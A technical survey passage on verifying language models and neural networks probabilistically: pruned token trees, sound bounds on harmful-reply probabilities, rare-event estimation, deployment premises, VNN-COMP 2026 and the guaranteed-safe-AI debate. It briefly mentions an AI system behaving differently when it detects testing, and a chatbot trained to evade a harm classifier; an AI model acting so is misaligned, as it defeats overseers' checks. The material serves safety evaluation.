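Before the softmax function turns a language model's token scores into probabilities, the program divides the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures make them more equal. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

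The next token depends on everything written before it, so the state has to be the whole text so far, including the prompt. Each possible next token leads to a different new state, and a special token ends the reply.

Every text has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token. Paths that split therefore never meet again, and no path returns to an earlier state, so the chain is a tree. Because the tree has no loops, there is no system of equations to solve. Each finished text gets the value 1 or 0, and each unfinished text gets the weighted average of its continuations' values. But the tree grows exponentially, since each additional token multiplies the number of texts by the size of the vocabulary.

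*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens to longer texts. A model reads only a limited number of tokens, its context window. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest, so different texts can lead to the same state and the chain has loops. The chain is also finite. A toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and the paper computes its whole transition matrix. For GPT-3, the paper puts the number of nonzero entries at about 10⁹⁶³². The methods below check replies much shorter than the window, so they only deal with the tree.

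### Labels for texts

A PCTL formula needs atomic propositions, and any program that evaluates a text can supply them. The program might search for a phrase, count certain words or run a sentiment classifier. For example, if "gender" is the number of male terms in the text minus the number of female terms, P=? [F gender > 0] is the probability that male terms outnumber female ones at some point.

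The operator F ("at some point") also applies to unfinished texts. The reply "He thanked her and her coach" has a gender count of 1 after the first word and −1 at the end, so it satisfies both F gender > 0 and F gender < 0. Checking only complete replies of five tokens requires a formula that includes the length, such as F (step = 5 ∧ gender > 0).

The computed probability is about the label, so a reply that the classifier misjudges counts on the wrong side.

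### LLMCHECKER

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) makes the tree small enough to check by keeping only likely tokens. Its program, LLMCHECKER, sorts the possible next tokens by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has kept k tokens. The remaining probability goes to a terminal state. The program repeats this for L tokens and passes the chain to Storm.

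This works best when a few tokens hold most of the probability. On 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens of the Gemma models held more than 90% of the probability on average, while Llama 2 spread it more widely.

For the prompt "The player won because", Gross and colleagues used α = 0.8, k = 15 and five new tokens:

| Model | States | Leans male | Leans female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | about 260,000 | 0.0365 | 0.0030 |
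| Genstruct-7B | about 30,000 | 0.0224 | 0.0011 |
| Gemma-2B | about 17,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0001 |
| Llama-2-7B | about 190,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |

BERT and Gemma-7B produced no useful text for this prompt. Encoding Mistral's chain took more than six hours, and Storm then took about seven hours per query.

Other labels needed much smaller chains. Gemma-7B had a 0.33 probability of continuing the opening words of *Lolita* with text very close to the original, and Gemma-2B had a 0.06 probability. After "The exam was", the probability of clearly positive text was 0.10 for Gemma-7B and 0.01 for Llama 2. Each result applies to one exact prompt. Replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" gave a much higher probability of male-leaning text than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock".

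### What pruning leaves out

The results that Gross and colleagues call exact are exact only for the pruned chain. They are lower bounds for the language model itself, because the kept texts have their original probabilities and the pruned texts can only add to the total.

Suppose the kept tokens hold 95% of the probability at each of ten steps. The checked tree then holds 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the total probability, and about 40% lies outside it. If the texts in the tree that break a rule have a total probability of 0.03, the true probability of breaking the rule is between 0.03 and about 0.43.

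With α = 0.8 and five steps, the tree may hold as little as 33% of the probability, or less where the limit of 15 tokens takes effect. Mistral's text could therefore still lean male with a probability above 0.7. The ranking of the models is also uncertain, since pruning may have removed more of Llama 2's probability than of the others'. One readability check used α = 0.6 over ten tokens, so its tree may hold as little as 0.6% of the probability, or less where the limit of three tokens per step takes effect.

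The longer the reply, the more of the probability a method has to keep at each step. To lose at most 5% over ten tokens, it has to keep 99.5% at each step, and over 100 tokens it has to keep 99.95%.

A method could instead rescale the kept probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The chain would then have no unknown state, but it would describe a different generator. Suppose that at each of ten steps, the pruned 5% includes a token with probability 1% that breaks the rule. The model breaks the rule with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%. The rescaled chain gives 0, while the chain with an unknown state gives a range from 0 to 0.40, which is wide but contains the true value. Rescaling can also overestimate the probability. It would turn the 0.03 in the earlier example into 0.05, even if all the pruned texts obeyed the rule.

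Many text generators discard unlikely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest before drawing one. A rescaled Markov chain describes such a generator correctly if it uses the same cut-offs.

LLMCHECKER does not rescale the kept probabilities. Gross and colleagues considered doing so but decided to stay close to the model's own probabilities. A sound interval can therefore be computed from their chain, although they report only its lower end. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, also leave the kept probabilities unscaled, and find that models which refuse the same requests can differ greatly in how likely they are to give harmful replies.

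### Perfect test accuracy and unchecked probability

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, report lower and upper bounds on a property's probability. Their method keeps every token with a probability of at least 0.5%, drops texts whose total probability falls below 0.0001, and stops after 20 tokens. It assigns the probability it cuts off, without rescaling, to separate terminal states for unlikely and overlong texts. PRISM then computes the probability of each property in the resulting tree. For a property of finished texts, the true probability is at least the computed value and at most that value plus the probability cut off.

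They tested this on a small network that plans how to manufacture a part. The input describes the part by six features, such as its geometry and surface finish, and the output is a sequence of operations. There are 7,840 possible inputs and only 53 tokens. By convention, a plan starts with one primary operation that gives the part its shape, followed by any secondary operations and then any finishing ones. The network's developers had released eight versions, trained on 1% to 70% of the data:

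| Training data | Test accuracy | Mean probability of a complete plan | Share of inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 100% |

The third column gives the lower bound from the tree. Test accuracy measures only greedy decoding. If a program samples from the 15% version instead of decoding greedily, about 9% of its plans leave the checked tree, despite its perfect test accuracy.

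Those plans may break the ordering rule. Spieker and colleagues found no misordered plan in the tree of any version trained on at least 10% of the data. As they point out, a result of 0 doesn't prove that a violation cannot happen. For the 15% version, it shows only that sampling breaks the rule with an average probability of at most 0.093.

The definite violation comes from the 1% version. A shortest-path search, like the one used to find counterexamples in ordinary Markov chains, returned a plan that begins with grinding, a finishing operation. Greedy decoding never produces this plan, but the network generates it with probability 0.0035 for that input.

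A *coverage curve* shows, for each threshold θ, the share of test inputs for which a correctly ordered plan has a verified probability of at least θ. The last column of the table gives its value at θ = 0.9. The curve differs between the 15% and 30% versions, although they have the same test accuracy. The verified probabilities are lower bounds, so the true coverage is at least as high as the curve shows, and pruning too much probability may be the reason an input is not covered.

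Two remedies helped a little. Exploring the most important pruned branches reduced the median unresolved probability from 4.8% to 3.5% in five rounds for the 30% version, but only from 92.9% to 91.9% for the 1% version. Lowering the token threshold to 0.01% still left 1.9% unresolved for the 70% version. Spieker and colleagues attribute this remainder to valid alternative plans, but their method didn't follow those branches to the end.

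In a second test, a network with about 2,700 tokens wrote molecules as strings of characters, and a chemistry program checked whether each finished string described a possible molecule. The average chain had 13,150 states and took eight minutes to build. For 110 of 200 short prompts, the tree contained no valid molecule. For the other 90, invalid strings accounted for about two thirds of the total probability of finished strings.

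### Expanding the likeliest text first

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses branch and bound instead of fixing in advance which tokens to keep. It always works on the unresolved text with the highest probability. If the text is unfinished, one run of the network gives the probabilities of all its continuations. If it is finished, a fixed rule or classifier determines whether it is acceptable.

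Suppose a reply starts with "Sorry" with probability 0.7, "Sure" with 0.2 and something else with 0.1. The program expands "Sorry" first. If "Sorry" alone is an acceptable reply and the model stops there with probability 0.9, the lower bound on the probability of an acceptable reply rises from 0 to 0.63. The program then expands "Sure". If "Sure" alone is unacceptable and the model stops there with probability 0.5, the upper bound falls from 1 to 0.9. The gap between the bounds equals the unresolved probability, including that of any tokens the program discards to save memory, so the bounds are sound at every stage.

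Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order needs fewer network runs to resolve every text above a given probability. Another order may still narrow the bounds faster, since a less likely text may be closer to its end.

The experiments covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using adversarial prompts and replies of at most 32 tokens. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of an acceptable reply is below 0.9. For toxic language, the program proved 281 of 300 prompts risky for Gemma-3-12B, using 595 network runs per prompt on average. A baseline that samples replies and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones proved 52 risky, with 2,166 runs per prompt.

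An ordinary statistical test would be a stronger competitor. On average, Gemma assigned at least 68% of its probability to toxic replies. If the true rate were only 10%, the chance of finding 14 or more toxic replies in a sample of 20 would be about two in ten billion. Sampling 20 replies takes at most 640 network runs.

Proving a prompt safe is harder. On toxicity, the average gap between the bounds was still 0.22 to 0.39, depending on the model. The method can show that a failure is common, but proving that one is rarer than one in a million would require resolving 99.9999% of the probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rigorous lower bound on the probability of harmful replies in cases where plain sampling usually gives 0. Wadhwa and colleagues note that this approach can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

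### Estimating rare outputs

Rare failures matter because popular models answer billions of messages a day. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

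To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they use *importance sampling*, which draws texts from an altered distribution q in which harmful ones are more common. To correct for this, each harmful text x gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution, and harmless texts get zero. A harmful text that is 1,000 times as likely under q therefore counts as a thousandth of an observation. The average weight is an unbiased estimate as long as q can produce every harmful text that p can. For language models, both probabilities are easy to compute as products of token probabilities. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the estimates matched those from plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. However, if q seldom produces one kind of harmful text, most estimates will be too low.

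*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model. Its method resembles multilevel splitting. It pauses before the replies are finished, copies the promising ones and drops some of the others. Copies share the weight of their originals, so a reply with weight 0.01 might become ten replies with weight 0.001 each. Each copy continues with new random tokens, whereas copies in the splitting methods for classifiers had to move at random and could stay too close to their originals. The estimate is exactly unbiased however the method decides what to copy. Ideally, it would decide using each unfinished reply's probability of leading to the rare event, which is the reachability probability that a model checker would compute.

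*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a model outputs a particular next token when the randomness is in the prompt. The prompt's tokens are drawn independently, and decoding is greedy. The target probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each estimation method could run the network only 65,536 times. The models had one to four layers, which made them small enough for Wu and Hilton to check the estimates against more than four billion random prompts.

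Importance sampling was the most accurate, but it has to find prompts that trigger the output. Another of their methods avoids this by splitting the network's internal values for each prompt into two uncorrelated parts, then combining every first part with every second part, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, though. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this method tends to overestimate rare events, while importance sampling often finds no trigger and returns 0. They applied multilevel splitting to the internal values instead, which reduced the bias but relies on fitting a distribution to them. The method that overestimates could still score better when they penalised underestimates heavily.

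*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test set to predict the highest probability of a harmful output among a much larger number of queries. The method estimates the probability p of a harmful output for each test query. It assumes that for the worst queries, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 queries has p = 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, then −log p halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000.

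Each forecast used at most 1,000 queries to predict the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Each forecast is based on the ten worst queries in the test set and assumes that users' queries will come from the same distribution as the test set.

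## From a verified probability to a deployed system

Suppose a verifier proves that a network fails with probability below 0.001. To conclude that the deployed system will fail less than once in a thousand uses, we need four more premises:

- The inputs or noise in use follow the distribution that the proof assumed.
- The model of the environment is right.
- The formal property expresses what people want.
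- The arithmetic in the proof matches the arithmetic of the running system.

The proof itself doesn't establish any of them.

### When the noise changes

The small network y = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) from earlier sections fails when x₁ + x₂ reaches 1. With independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.2 on each input, this happens with probability 0.0002, so a proved bound of 0.001 is correct. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the probability is 0.009, nine times the bound.

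When a network has many inputs, a bound on its failure probability at one noise level may not limit that probability at a slightly higher level. If 784 inputs have independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the Euclidean length of the noise vector is almost always close to √784 σ = 28σ. A network that fails exactly when this length exceeds 30.5σ has a failure probability of about 0.0002. If the standard deviation rises by 20% to 1.2σ, the typical length becomes 33.6σ and the network fails with probability 0.9999. Few trained networks would change so abruptly, but the bound doesn't rule it out, because the two noise distributions hardly overlap.

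One approach is to limit how far the real distribution can differ from the assumed one. If every set of inputs is at most c times as probable in use as in the proof, then so is the set of failing inputs, and the real failure probability is at most c times the proved bound. This rarely helps with 784 normal inputs. If the assumed standard deviation is 1% too high, c is 1.01⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 2,400, and if it is too low, no finite c works. A better approach is to recompute the probability of the boxes already proved safe by branch-and-bound, using the new distribution.

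The new distribution still has to be estimated, and deployment can change it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of people who drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. Data collected before that change would not represent the traffic the vehicles then face.

### When the model of the environment is wrong

For a controller, small errors in the model add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably satisfies a property for n steps in the model then satisfies it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

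The same reasoning works when the proof gives a failure probability p instead of certainty. We can pair each real run with a run of the model that takes the same steps until the first discrepancy. A real run can fail only if its partner fails or a discrepancy occurs, so

Pr(real failure) ≤ p + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With p = 10⁻⁶, ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, the right-hand side is 9.5%, almost all of it from errors in the model. Reducing it to about 0.1% would require ε = 10⁻⁶. The bound is pessimistic because it counts every discrepancy as a failure. An interval MDP can give a tighter bound if the user knows a range for each transition probability.

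A value for ε is hard to justify. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper, points to methods that learn a model of the environment together with a measurable error, and proposes that agents refine and verify their models as they act. But such a measurement comes from situations the agent has already met, so it again depends on the premise about distributions. Average accuracy is also a poor guide, because a model could predict 99.9% of steps correctly and still be wrong about the few just before a collision. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors in observations, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

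People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, as with the adversary in an MDP. This avoids predicting what people will do, but a large set makes the guarantee weak or impossible. If a pedestrian may step into the road at any moment, a verifier can't prove any moving car safe.

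### When the property misses the point

A system can satisfy a formula and still be one that nobody wants, like Mistral's policy on the frozen lake. Adding a second property can rule out such a system, but some requirements have no obvious formula.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the person who follows it, so the property requires a very detailed model of the world. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" is harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about which borderline cases count as harm.

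A partial solution is to write the formula in a logic such as PCTL and use a trained classifier to label texts as harmful. The guarantee then depends on the classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier misses a fraction m of the harmful replies, and a verifier proves that it flags a reply with probability at most 0.001. The probability of a harmful reply is then at most 0.001/(1 − m). If m is 20%, this bound is 0.00125. But if developers trained the chatbot to avoid being flagged, the classifier may miss most of its remaining harmful replies. If m is 99%, the bound rises to 0.1.

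The premise is much safer for narrow systems. Engineers routinely write specifications for controllers, such as avoiding collisions or staying within a safe region.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most proofs about networks treat weights and inputs as real numbers, while computers round after almost every operation. Consider a network with one input x between 0.5 and 1:

z = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) and y = z − 16,777,216

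In real arithmetic y equals x, so y is provably positive with probability 1. The usual 32-bit floating-point format can't represent any number strictly between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so a computer rounds the sum down to 16,777,216 and returns y = 0 for every input, which makes the actual probability 0.

Trained networks seldom have such weights, and rounding usually changes their outputs only slightly. If rounding changes y by at most r, we can bound the probability that y > r instead of y > 0, and the result also covers the rounded network. Changing the threshold often has little effect on the probability. For y = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) on the unit square, with r = 10⁻⁶, y lies between 0 and r with a probability of about one in a million. Adversarial robustness is more sensitive, because a single input with y in that range can change the verdict.

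The verifier also rounds its calculations, and a bound rounded in the wrong direction may be false. Boetius and colleagues say the bounds from their branch and bound algorithm hold "with absolute certainty", but their definitions and theorems are about functions of real numbers. The bounds therefore aren't guaranteed for a network running in 32-bit arithmetic unless someone adds a margin for rounding. Kohlen and colleagues' verified solver rounds its bounds outwards, but it works on MDPs, not on networks.

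COOL-MC and the sampling methods avoid part of the problem because they run the network itself, so their results include the effect of rounding on its decisions. The deployed system still has to use the same arithmetic, because another processor may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits of the sum.

### VNN-COMP 2026

Rounding has also caused trouble in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, which began in 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered 13 tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The tool must prove that the property holds for every permitted input or find a counterexample.

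All the questions therefore have yes-or-no answers, not probabilities. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups, including aircraft collision avoidance, image classification, malware detection and power grids. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers then rescaled the scores so that the best tool in each group got 100.

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Problems solved | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
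|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |

α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. PyRAT's developers state that it accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

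A high score doesn't mean that the proofs cover realistic changes in the input. One group of problems concerns a camera moving inside a room, and the designers of those problems give a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre as an example.

Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it broke the constraints by no more than a small tolerance, but this changed the problem. If a property covers inputs from 0 to 1 and the network fails only at 1.00001, one tool could correctly prove the property while another reported a counterexample outside the permitted range, and both answers would count as correct.

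In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. They ran the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program and checked the output. If the output violated the property with no tolerance, the counterexample was valid. If it did so only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still got full points, but the organisers didn't use the result to penalise tools that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this program rounds too, so in borderline cases the verdict can still depend on the software.

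A claim that a property holds is harder to check. The organisers usually don't know the right answer and treat such a claim as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which came twelfth, searches sampled inputs for violations and can't prove that none exists. It still reported 204 properties as holding, and the organisers counted only two of all its answers as incorrect. Two groups of problems, meant to catch false claims, have known answers or hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. In the longer term, the organisers want to require a proof that a separate program can check.

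### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend quantitative guarantees to AI systems far more capable than the controllers in this report. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves a bound relative to that model. They argue that testing can't give enough assurance for such systems, because testers may miss failures and a system might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

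Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, rejects the first part. A proof that an AI system won't harm people would need a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology, as well as accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson thinks these sciences have nothing like a complete set of rules, and that even with one, nobody could collect accurate enough data.

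Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this. They accept that some facts, such as whether a molecule is toxic to humans, can't be derived from physics alone, and they propose inferring these from data with cautious allowances for uncertainty. They also argue that if a system can carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate models are possible. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit.

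The argument from dangerous plans is the weaker of these. A safety proof can require a much more accurate model than a plan does, because the proof has to cover everything that might go wrong, while the plan only needs to succeed in one way. A network could also act on knowledge that no one can extract from its weights and audit. The point about explicit assumptions is sound, but making assumptions explicit doesn't make the resulting bound small. If the real uncertainty about the model is 10%, the guarantee can't be much better than 90%.

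A collaborator of Dalrymple's co-author Ben Goldhaber commented on Dickson's post, agreeing with most of the specific points but drawing different conclusions. He expected that within a decade adversaries would be more powerful and AI systems much better at mathematics, so the slow adoption of formal methods in the past might be a poor guide to the future. Such AI systems would speed up the search for proofs but wouldn't supply the missing measurements.

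The disagreement extends to policy. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argued that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without such bounds are. The speaker in another FAR.AI talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that some proposals would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a priority but notes that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". It also suggests applying guarantees to only some parts of a system, which seems more realistic for now.

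### Proofs about code and proofs about networks

AI has made formal proofs about software much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its researchers and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

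These are proofs about ordinary programs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that a program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled processor and operating system. "No crash" has a precise meaning for any program, including one that runs a neural network. But such a program can run without crashing and still classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Proving that it never makes this mistake requires a property of the network's decisions, which raises all the difficulties described above.

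The premises about models and specifications also apply to code. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports on a formally verified program that ran 105 million times without a memory error in the application code. The tests still found two bugs, both in parts the proofs didn't cover. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications and choosing the right model.

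If proofs about code are easy to produce, one way to benefit from them is to replace the network with code. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI* described a toy case in which an automated process studied a network that had learned to add numbers, wrote a Python program to do the same, and proved the program correct for all numbers. The Singapore Consensus also lists this approach, and illustrates its limits with the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises their mother as they do.
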